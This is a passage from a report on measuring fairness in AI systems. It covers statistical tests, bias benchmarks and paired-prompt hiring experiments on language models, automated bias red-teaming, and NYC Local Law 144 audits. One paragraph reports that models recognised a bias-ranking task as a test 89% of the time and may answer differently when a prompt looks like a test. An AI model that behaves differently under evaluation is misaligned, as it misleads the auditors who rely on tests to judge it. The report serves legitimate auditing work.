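An assessor usually wants to know how the system treats people of this kind in general, including next year's applicants. Last year's applicants are only a sample of those people, so the results have sampling error even if the deployer's log covers every decision it made last year. A complete log eliminates sampling error only for questions about what happened that year.

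An assessor who checks enough groups will find a gap somewhere, even when the system treats every group alike. If each of 20 independent comparisons has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The assessor could require stronger evidence for each comparison, lowering its false-alarm risk to 0.25%, but would then miss more real gaps.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The assessor calculates a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if there were no real gap, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 comparisons, the limit is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the next, and so on up to 5% for the largest. The assessor finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then flags that comparison and every comparison ranked before it. Under suitable conditions, no more than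 5% of flags will be false on average.

**Small groups.** Combining characteristics quickly leaves few people in each group. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and disability status make 80 combinations, so 2,000 applicants would average 25 in each. The usual formula for the margin of error is unreliable in groups this small. If a system selects none of ten older disabled women, the formula gives a margin of error of zero around their 0% selection rate, yet a system that selects a quarter of such women in the long run would select none of ten about one time in eighteen. Ferrara proposes a method for these cases that combines Bayesian modelling with mathematical limits on how far an estimate is likely to differ from the true value. Such methods can avoid false confidence, but a selection rate estimated from ten people will still be very uncertain.

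### Whether a gap is large enough to matter

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. If a system selects 50% of one group of 100,000 people and 49% of another group the same size, the margin of error is only 0.4 points, so the 1-point gap is real. Whether the gap matters depends on how large a difference somebody has decided to tolerate.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, build the tolerance into the test. They write ε for a group's true disparity, measured in the direction that would harm it against a reference such as the overall selection rate, and ε₀ for the largest acceptable disparity. The test compares two hypotheses:

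H₀: 0 ≤ ε ≤ ε₀  against  H₁: ε > ε₀

It uses a method called empirical likelihood, which finds how well the data can fit a given disparity if the assessor gives some cases more weight and others less. The test statistic is:

T = −2 log (best fit with ε between 0 and ε₀ / best fit with any ε of 0 or more)

If T exceeds 2.71, the assessor certifies a violation. In large samples, the risk of wrongly certifying one is 5% when the disparity is exactly at the tolerance, and falls towards zero when the disparity is smaller. The test also gives a lower bound that the true disparity probably exceeds. A simpler calculation illustrates the possible results, using the ordinary formula for the gap between two groups and a tolerance of 5 points.

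| People in each group | Selection rates | Gap | Lower bound | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% and 40% | 10 points | Below 0 | No gap established |
| 1,000 | 50% and 40% | 10 points | 6.4 points | Gap exceeds the tolerance |
| 100,000 | 50% and 49% | 1 point | 0.6 points | Gap established, but not above the tolerance |

Tang and colleagues offer separate tests for early warnings, when missing a harmful gap is worse than raising a false alarm. These tests detect violations more readily but raise more false alarms when the disparity is close to the tolerance. An internal team deciding what to investigate might prefer them, but a regulator about to impose a fine should probably use the stricter test.

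Failing to certify a violation does not show that a system is fair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) nevertheless certifies fairness when the confidence interval for each group's disparity includes zero. An owner could then pass by testing very few people, because a small sample produces a wide interval. A system with a 10-point gap would pass with 100 people in each group. A better rule is to certify a system only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The owner of a small dataset then has to collect more data before claiming that the system is fair.

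### Monitoring after the first assessment

Selection rates are the easiest metric to monitor because the deployer knows them immediately. The deployer can also track the mix of applicants, the distribution of scores and how often staff overrule the system, broken down by group. Error rates come later, since a borrower may take years to default, and measuring them requires a continuing supply of control samples. A deployer may therefore discover a problem long after it began if it waits for error rates, but may mistake a change in the applicants for a change in the system if it monitors only selection rates.

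How often to test depends on how quickly new cases arrive. An assessor needs about 750 people in each group to measure a gap between rates near 50% and 40% to within 5 percentage points. A national benefits system might handle that many in a day, but an employer with 50 applicants a month from each group would need 15 months, and the gaps in its monthly fairness reports would mostly be due to chance. Some changes also warrant a new test outside the regular schedule. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* recommends retesting whenever the data, the model or the surrounding software changes.

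Frequent testing brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. A deployer that tests new data every week, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Sequential tests, such as those in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), let an assessor check results as they arrive while controlling the overall risk of a false alarm.

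NIST advises deciding in advance how to respond to a gap but does not specify the responses. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes four: mitigate, collect more data, monitor, or take no action. Its rule is based on the size of the gap, the probability that it exceeds an actionable threshold, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the smaller group. The costs of acting and of waiting determine how strong the evidence must be. In simulations, the rule reduced the average cost of decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone, and produced fewer false alarms and missed biases.

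That saving depends on the costs built into the simulations, and a real deployer may weigh a missed bias differently from the people the bias harms. "Collect more data" could also become a permanent answer to small groups whose members will never be numerous enough. A deadline for the deployer to act on the evidence it has would help.

In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that monitoring often ends with a report when it should lead to a decision about whether the system may stay in use. Alsayed, who is affiliated with an AI assurance company, proposes predefined escalation levels and a reassessment after every repair. The paper's tests on facial recognition systems illustrate how a system can look acceptable on a single metric while its results remain unstable.

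A small change in the threshold can make a system fail a fairness test it had passed, even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose a hiring tool scores 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 200 women and 210 men score above 0.7. With a threshold of 0.7, the selection rates are 20% and 21%. Another 100 women and 200 men score between 0.6 and 0.7. If the employer has more vacancies and lowers the threshold to 0.6, the rates become 30% and 41%, and the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 11.

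*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example with error rates. The base rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B, and the scores are calibrated for both groups.

| | Group A, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.50 | Group B, threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 26.7% | 9.3% | 26.9% |
| False negative rate | 28.2% | 52.6% | 26.6% |
| Share of flags that are right | 73.1% | 68.5% | 54% |

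The last figure follows from the others. With the lower threshold, the system nearly meets equalised odds but flags about 41% of group B, up from 21%. A deployer that had passed a predictive parity test would now fail it.

This matters particularly when repairing a live system. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that deployers often have to correct problems too quickly to retrain the whole model, and moving a threshold is one of the fastest alternatives. An assessor can calculate the fairness metrics across the range of thresholds the deployer might use, so that staff can see the effect of a change before they make it.

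## Testing chatbots and other generative systems for fairness

Most fairness metrics start from a table that records each person's group, the decision made about them and the outcome. A chatbot's records often lack all three. When someone asks a chatbot how to negotiate a salary, the operator may know nothing about the user beyond what they typed. The reply is advice, which neither selects nor rejects anyone. There are also many good answers to the question, so an assessor can't count false positives.

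The large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots have many other uses, so their developers cannot set one fairness target in advance. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose information about the system's context and supply chain, and evaluate it under different designs and inputs, so that people closer to a particular use can act on the results. It does not prescribe outcomes such as selection rates within 80% of each other.

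The right test depends on whom the system could treat unfairly. When an employer uses a language model to sift CVs, the person at risk is the applicant, who never sees the model's reply. The assessor can usually extract a "yes", a score or a rank from that reply and calculate much the same metrics as for any other hiring tool. When people chat with a model directly, the person at risk is the user, and the assessor has to compare the answers different users receive. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls these third-person and first-person fairness. It points out that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

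### Question benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Parrish and colleagues published a well-known one for bias, BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering), in 2022. Its questions test whether a model relies on stereotypes. In an invented example of the format, an older man and a younger man ask for help at a bank, and the model is asked which of them could not use the app. The text doesn't show which man it was, so the right answer is that there is not enough information. Another version adds that the younger man had forgotten how to log in. The right answer is then the younger man, although the stereotype points to the older one.

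*Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026), which adapts BBQ to stereotypes in the Philippines, explains that the benchmark scores the two versions differently. When the text contains the answer, the bias score is:

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers that name someone) − 1

BBQ's bias score runs from −1, when every answer that names a person goes against the stereotype, to +1, when every one fits it. When the text does not contain the answer, BBQ multiplies this score by the share of questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model is asked 100 such questions, replies 90 times that it cannot tell, and gives the stereotyped answer to 8 of the other 10. Its score is (2 × 0.8 − 1) × 0.1, or 0.06, while a model that always replies that it cannot tell scores 0.

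BBQ can detect a model that relies on stereotypes when information is missing, but it does not test whether the model would shortlist men and women at the same rate. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests using BBQ only to test for stereotypes and prejudiced content. For biased decisions, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends no public benchmark, because the definition of fairness and the correct answers depend on the use. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) found that many widely used benchmarks represent groups unevenly or contain artefacts from how people labelled them, which can distort the results.

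### A paired-prompt test from prompt to statistic

An assessor can test a language model for hiring bias with the same kind of paired applications as any other hiring tool.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran such a test on 14 language models. They copied the design of a field experiment in which economists sent fictitious applications to large American companies.

1. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made up four candidates for each.
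2. They wrote two copies of each candidate's profile, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively black name. Education, work history, age and sex stayed the same. This gave 24,024 complete pairs.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.
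4. They counted the pairs in which the two copies received different answers.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named copy received a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the black-named copy did in 443. The other 22,628 pairs received the same answer twice and so do not affect the gap:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain this. If the name made no difference, the 1,396 mismatched pairs should split roughly evenly. The test statistic is:

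χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 185.6

By chance alone, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Because each advertisement appears in four pairs, Gao and colleagues also recalculated the gap on random samples of whole advertisements, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

The same counts give the *decision-flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, which is one of the metrics IMDA suggests. Here it is 1,396 out of 24,024, or 5.8%. An assessor should report both this rate and the gap, because if a model flipped 500 pairs in each direction, the gap would be zero even though 1,000 candidates would have had a different result under another name.

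The other 13 models, all from 2024 or later, showed either no clear racial gap or a gap in favour of black names. In the table, a positive figure means a gap in favour of white or male names.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Sex gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

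Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suspect that changes in training caused it. That may be right, but their older generation consists of a single model. Either way, an assessor who tests only for bias against black or female applicants would miss most of the gaps in this study, which matters because equality law also protects white and male applicants.

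### Separating bias from noise

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and setting the temperature to zero does not fully prevent this. An assessor therefore needs to repeat some prompts unchanged to measure how much the answers vary.

Assessors can mistake noise for bias when they compare the gap between several groups with the gap between two runs of the same prompt. Suppose two runs typically give scores 2 points apart, and an assessor tests six groups and finds 4.5 points between the highest and the lowest. Noise alone would produce that gap, because the range of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the difference between two. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *AgentFairBench* and acknowledge making the mistake in an earlier draft, where they read a ratio of 2.4 as substantial bias.

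Their corrected study covers 7,909 decisions by four models in hiring, lending and medical triage. It found a consistent ordering of the groups in 4 of 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt, all of them in hiring. In those four, white men's names received the lowest scores, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. One combination also failed the four-fifths rule, with selection rates of 50% for white men's names and 64.6% for black women's. Those rates come from 24 profiles that the model judged twice, so the gap is seven decisions.

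In Morla and colleagues' study, the model made each decision in a single reply, not as a multi-step agent as the benchmark's name suggests. Some prompts asked the model to reason, simulate a panel of reviewers or say whether it wanted more information, but the disparities did not rise steadily as the prompts became more elaborate. An agent that looked up applicants online might find different material about different people, which this design would not detect.

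### Comparing answers to different users

Some chatbots store a user's name and use it in later conversations. An assessor can send the same message with different stored names and compare the replies. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* explains that slight differences no single user would notice could still add up to reinforce a stereotype across hundreds of millions of users.

A user's age can justify a different answer, but a first name alone rarely does, which makes it a convenient thing to vary.

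Somebody then has to judge the replies, and there are usually too many for people to read. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses several language models as judges and takes the majority vote. They mark each reply for four faults:

- treating one position as the only defensible one
- using loaded contrasts, or hedging one side's claims more than the other's
- leaving out one side's facts or arguments
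- making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence

Marking faults in this way turns open-ended text into yes-or-no data. If the judges found a fault in 12% of replies to one group of users and 7% of replies to another, an assessor could calculate the gap and its margin of error as usual.

The method works best for the first reply. An assessor cannot replay a whole conversation under another name, because a different first reply might have led the user to write something else. An assessor can instead have another language model play the user. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), which covers an AI interviewer from the company Eightfold, relied on interviews with simulated candidates for its analysis by race because there was little historical data. Simulated candidates can be produced cheaply and in large numbers, but real applicants may speak differently, and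 a model told to imitate a group may reproduce a stereotype of it.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it. The bias section of Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers political even-handedness, the BBQ bias benchmark and election integrity. None of these tests how the model judges job or loan applicants, so an employer who wants to use it for hiring will need other evidence that it is fair.

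The even-handedness test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) also uses paired prompts, to check whether a model treats opposing political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model could score well by refusing both sides equally, so evaluators need to report the refusal rate with the score.

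These figures also depend on the grader. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade the replies, then regraded 250 prompts with GPT-5. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* reports that OpenAI ran its own political bias evaluation of GPT-5, using 500 prompts and based on its internal rulebook for how its models should behave. The article adds that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. Scores from different developers' tests are therefore not comparable.

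*Poli-Bias* (2026) asks models to analyse pairs of legally equivalent situations involving different countries. It also includes control pairs to measure how much the answers would differ anyway, so it accounts for noise better than a bare percentage does. All seven models scored 0.50 to 2.11 points worse on its bias index for the test pairs than for the controls, and every model's confidence interval excludes zero.

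Political even-handedness matters to a company that sells the same chatbot to everyone, but it is only loosely connected to discrimination law. Political opinion as such is not one of the UK's nine protected characteristics, although some philosophical beliefs are covered. A chatbot that describes both parties' tax policies fairly could still discriminate, for example by giving women worse career advice than men.

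### Red-teaming and real conversations

A fixed set of questions covers only the biases its writers thought of. Red-teamers look for others, and software can automate part of that search. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025) describes a program that asks a model questions about different groups and has a second model judge the answers. The program then rewrites the questions and moves into new subjects, concentrating on those where bias seems more likely, such as parental care. The judge gives a high score only to bias that the user didn't ask for and that is irrelevant to the question. The program can also replace explicit mentions of sex or race with first names, which is closer to how people write.

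Red-teaming shows how bad a model's answers can be, but not how often ordinary users receive such answers, because red teams search for questions that produce them. If 30 of a red team's final 100 questions produce biased replies, it does not follow that ordinary users would get biased replies 30% of the time.

To estimate how often a chatbot gives biased replies, an assessor needs a large random sample of real conversations. If 1 conversation in 1,000 contains a biased reply, someone who reads 500 has a 61% chance of finding none. Reading about 3,000 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Privacy rules may limit who can read the conversations. Users from different groups also ask about different things, so a difference between the replies may come from the questions. To compare replies to the same questions, an assessor can take opening messages from real conversations, remove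 personal details and send them again under different names.

### Whether a good result carries over to a deployment

Critics of bias benchmarks argue that a good score predicts little about a particular deployment. *HALF* (2025) argues that most benchmarks are not grounded in real uses. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides direct evidence for this view from hiring, by making a simple test gradually more realistic.

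Researchers took about 110 real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to signal race and sex, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from about 2 points to 11. With a description of Meta, three leading commercial models of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

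The effect was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding made the gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black over white candidates and women over men. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Reading the models' explanations did not help either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the race or sex changed, and none of the explanations mentioned race or sex. Removing names was not enough. When the researchers replaced names with membership of a college alumni network, models favoured candidates linked to historically black colleges. Editing the model's internal activations to neutralise the patterns associated with race and sex did work, keeping the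 gaps below 2.5 points. An employer can do this only with a model whose internals it can access.

More recent models may behave better. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, ranked or made yes-or-no decisions about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap between black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Ratings were about 0.05 points higher for black names on a five-point scale.

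This is good evidence that current models show little bias by name in short, plain prompts. It does not contradict Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran did not add company descriptions or tell the models to be highly selective. They also used only 12 profiles in each domain. Running the 2025 prompts on the 2026 models would show whether the models have improved or the test was too easy.

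Models may also respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models sets of four identical applications under names from different racial groups and asked them to rank the candidates. The models always ranked them equally. When later asked what the request was for, the models answered 89% of the time that it was a test for bias. Recognising the test may not explain the ties, however, because the models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and a tie is the sensible answer to identical applications. To get an informative ranking, the researchers had to disguise the test by mixing stronger and weaker applications. Candidates listed first then gained 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any the researchers measured for race or sex in the rankings. Listing applicants alphabetically could therefore favour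 those whose names come first.

Tests of decisions can also miss bias in the advice that leads to them. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of CVs under different names. The facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied slightly with the name, mostly at the extremes and more in open-source models. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the evaluative summaries, the decisions shifted in both directions instead of consistently favouring one group. An audit that compares only average selection rates could miss this, but a decision-flip rate might detect it.

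Defenders of benchmarks can answer that an inexpensive, repeatable test is still useful for comparing models and noticing when an update makes one worse. *HALF* tries to make the scores more relevant by grouping tests by application and giving more weight to serious harms. It combines the results into one score out of 100, though it acknowledges that the classification of harms is subjective. A single score can also hide a bad result in hiring if the results for other applications are good.

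The critics are right that passing a benchmark is weak evidence of how fairly a model will handle an employer's own prompts and applicants. Failing one is more informative, because if a model favours one set of names even in a simple test, the employer has good reason to choose a different model or to test this one thoroughly.

### Singapore's tests of deployed applications

Singapore's approach is to test the whole application, including the prompts, filters and data that the deployer has added to the model. In February 2025, IMDA and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched a pilot to try this on products already in use. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms (AI Verify Foundation, *Assurance Pilot Main Report*, 2025).

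One participant was Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company whose product uses a language model to score candidates' answers to three interview questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI created artificial candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical answers, and compared their scores using impact ratios, with the four-fifths rule as the threshold. The scores varied from run to run, so the firm also had to determine how many repetitions it needed. The published case study does not give the ratios.

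The four-fifths rule seems too lenient for this design. It is meant for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups. When every candidate gives the same answers, any systematic difference in pass rates comes from the demographic details. A tool that passed 50% of men and 41% of women with identical answers would still meet the rule, with an impact ratio of 82%.

IMDA drew on the pilot for its *Starter Kit*, a voluntary guide to testing applications before launch. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, an earlier version covered four risks, but not biased decisions. The January 2026 version adds this risk and describes two kinds of test. *Parity testing* compares error rates between groups and needs a representative set of cases with verified correct answers. *Perturbation testing* changes one detail at a time, as in the paired prompts above, and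 can be done without correct answers.

For perturbation tests, IMDA advises deployers to vary indirect clues and combinations of characteristics as well as names. In Singapore, for example, a CV that mentions completed National Service suggests that the applicant is a male citizen. Deployers should also check whether the model's explanation changes even when the decision stays the same, since a model might recommend a woman for a stereotyped reason.

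For parity tests, the choice of metric depends partly on whether a person reviews the output. If a hiring tool's main purpose is to find qualified people and a recruiter checks its recommendations, IMDA suggests comparing true positive rates, because the recruiter can catch unsuitable candidates. This assumes the recruiter reviews candidates thoroughly and without bias. If no one reviews the recommendations, IMDA suggests comparing positive predictive values, so that a recommendation is equally reliable for each group.

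## Bias audits of hiring tools under New York City's law

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 specifies how fairness must be measured, a choice most assurance frameworks leave to the organisation that uses the system. The law requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year using a metric called the impact ratio, and to publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe it in *Null Compliance* (2024) as the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

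### What the law requires

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" (AEDTs), software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess candidates and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defines "substantially assists" narrowly. A tool meets this definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgement.

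Whether a tool is covered therefore depends on how the employer uses it as well as on the software. Suppose two employers buy the same tool for scoring CVs. One gives the score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The other doesn't need one because it gives the interview 40%, and the score and the test 30% each.

DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law covers early screening as well as final decisions. However, the law protects only people who have applied for a particular job and employees under consideration for promotion. It does not cover a tool that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, even if the tool invites mostly men.

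The employer must make sure an audit has taken place, though the vendor may arrange one that several customers share. The auditor must not work for the employer or the vendor, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

The employer then publishes a summary on its website, or links to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. For each group, it gives the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio. The employer must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for an alternative process, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, such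 as for a disabled applicant.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose audit shows a severe gap must publish the result, but the law does not require the employer to change or stop using the tool. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, and a separate body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, handles claims under the city's own discrimination law.

### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

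For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor compares each group's selection rate with the highest one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women.

For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor first finds the median score of the whole sample. A group's *scoring rate* is the share of its members who score above that median:

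impact ratio = group's scoring rate / scoring rate of the highest-scoring group

The auditor repeats the calculation for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, which makes 23 ratios. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

*The Rules of the City of New York* include a worked example of a tool that screens CVs. These are four of its 14 combined groups.

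| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Asian women | 295 | 135 | 45.8% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

The lowest ratio is based on 17 people. If the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. The summary must explain the omission and give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could work out the missing ratio.

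The impact ratio measures demographic parity, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample.

A more serious weakness of the scoring version is that it compares groups at the median score, which few employers use as their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1 for both. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women. The impact ratio for women is then 0.33, but the audit would still report a ratio of 1.

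### The four-fifths rule

People usually judge an impact ratio against 0.8, the threshold from the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a warning sign. A panel advising California's fair employment agency chose this threshold in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. DCWP (2023) said its calculations were consistent with section 1607.4 of those guidelines, which contains the rule, but did not adopt the threshold.

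The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025). A ratio below 0.8 does not prove unlawful discrimination, since an employer may be able to show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Under the 1978 guidelines, differences too small to bring the ratio below 0.8 can still be evidence of discrimination if they are statistically and practically significant, while larger differences carry less weight if they are based on few people.

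The four-fifths rule's federal standing weakened in 2025. The rule is used to apply the doctrine of *disparate impact*, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, which concerns a practice's effect rather than its intent. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue. But the four-fifths rule states what federal agencies would regard as evidence, so it matters less when those agencies are not looking for such cases. Employers now have more reason to worry about private lawsuits and about state and city law.

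### What the published audits contain

DCWP keeps no public collection of audits, so anyone who wants to compare them has to search employers' websites. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours doing this and found 44 reports from 31 organisations, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contain 116 audits, each covering one tool and job position. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants.

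| Finding | Share of the 116 audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Job position not identifiable | 62% |
| Date of first use not identifiable | 86% |

The 53% does not show that half the tools discriminate, because an audit in the city's format has 23 ratios and therefore many chances to produce one below 0.8. In a smaller set of 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. If each of 23 ratios independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 61% of audits would still contain at least one that did.

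Gerchick and colleagues also looked at each tool's results separately by sex, by race and by the two combined. Of these sets of results, 23% included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were for sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favoured a white group over a non-white one by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The other 59% showed no clear pattern, which is consistent with small groups producing some of the low ratios by chance.

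Some audits reported ratios above 1, which the definition rules out because no group can have a higher rate than the most selected group. These ratios appeared because some auditors used a different group as the comparator. Most of the audits with such ratios came from DCI Consulting Group and covered tools from the vendor HireVue. In the only other case, the auditor seems to have compared everyone with the most selected group among those above the 2% limit.

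The choice of comparator can change whether a group appears to pass. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of white applicants and 42% of black applicants. The ratio for black applicants is 0.70 if the comparator is the small group and 0.84 if it is white applicants, in which case the small group's ratio is 1.2. An auditor could reasonably ignore a tiny group whose high rate may be luck, but two auditors could then reach different results from the same data.

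A low ratio can also belong to the group that fared better, if being selected is bad for the applicant. Gerchick and colleagues left two HackerRank tools out of their analysis of ratios for this reason, including one that detects plagiarism. If such a tool flagged 4% of Asian applicants and 2% of white applicants, the formula would give Asian applicants a ratio of 1 and white applicants 0.5, although the Asian applicants were worse off.

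**Test data.** Auditors used historical data from real applicants in 75% of the reports and test data in 16%. The researchers could not tell which kind was used in the other 9%. The law allows test data when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. DCWP has not defined that phrase or set standards for test data because it wanted to let good practice develop.

Some auditors used poor test data. At least one audit used Python's random number generator to score invented applicants, so the scores had nothing to do with the hiring tool. In a large enough sample, about half of every group will score above the median and every impact ratio will be close to 1, however the tool treats real people. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

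**Pooled data.** Historical data can also be uninformative about a particular employer, because the law lets auditors combine data from many employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth selects 50 men and 20 women. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47% for women, a ratio of 0.94. The tenth employer can publish that figure, although its own ratio is 0.40.

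Readers often cannot tell how much of the data in an audit report came from the employer that published it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in reports from different employers. They think JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably all published results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. This would be legitimate if the analyses pooled data from several employers, but anyone who treated the reports as independent evidence would count the same applicants more than once.

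The law sets no pass mark, but some auditors supplied their own. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared tools to have "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, citing BABL AI's audits of a matching tool from Eightfold. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool in any respect. This is weaker evidence of leniency than it seems, because an employer that received a failing audit would have good reason not to publish it. Either way, a job applicant can learn very little from a published "pass".

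### How much the missing data could change

Auditors exclude people whose race or sex is unknown from the ratios and report only their number. In several audits, these people far outnumbered everyone else. Auditors cannot estimate race from names and addresses, because DCWP does not allow inferred data.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. Let *a* be the number of known applicants from a group, *s* the number of them selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate lies between two extremes:

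s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

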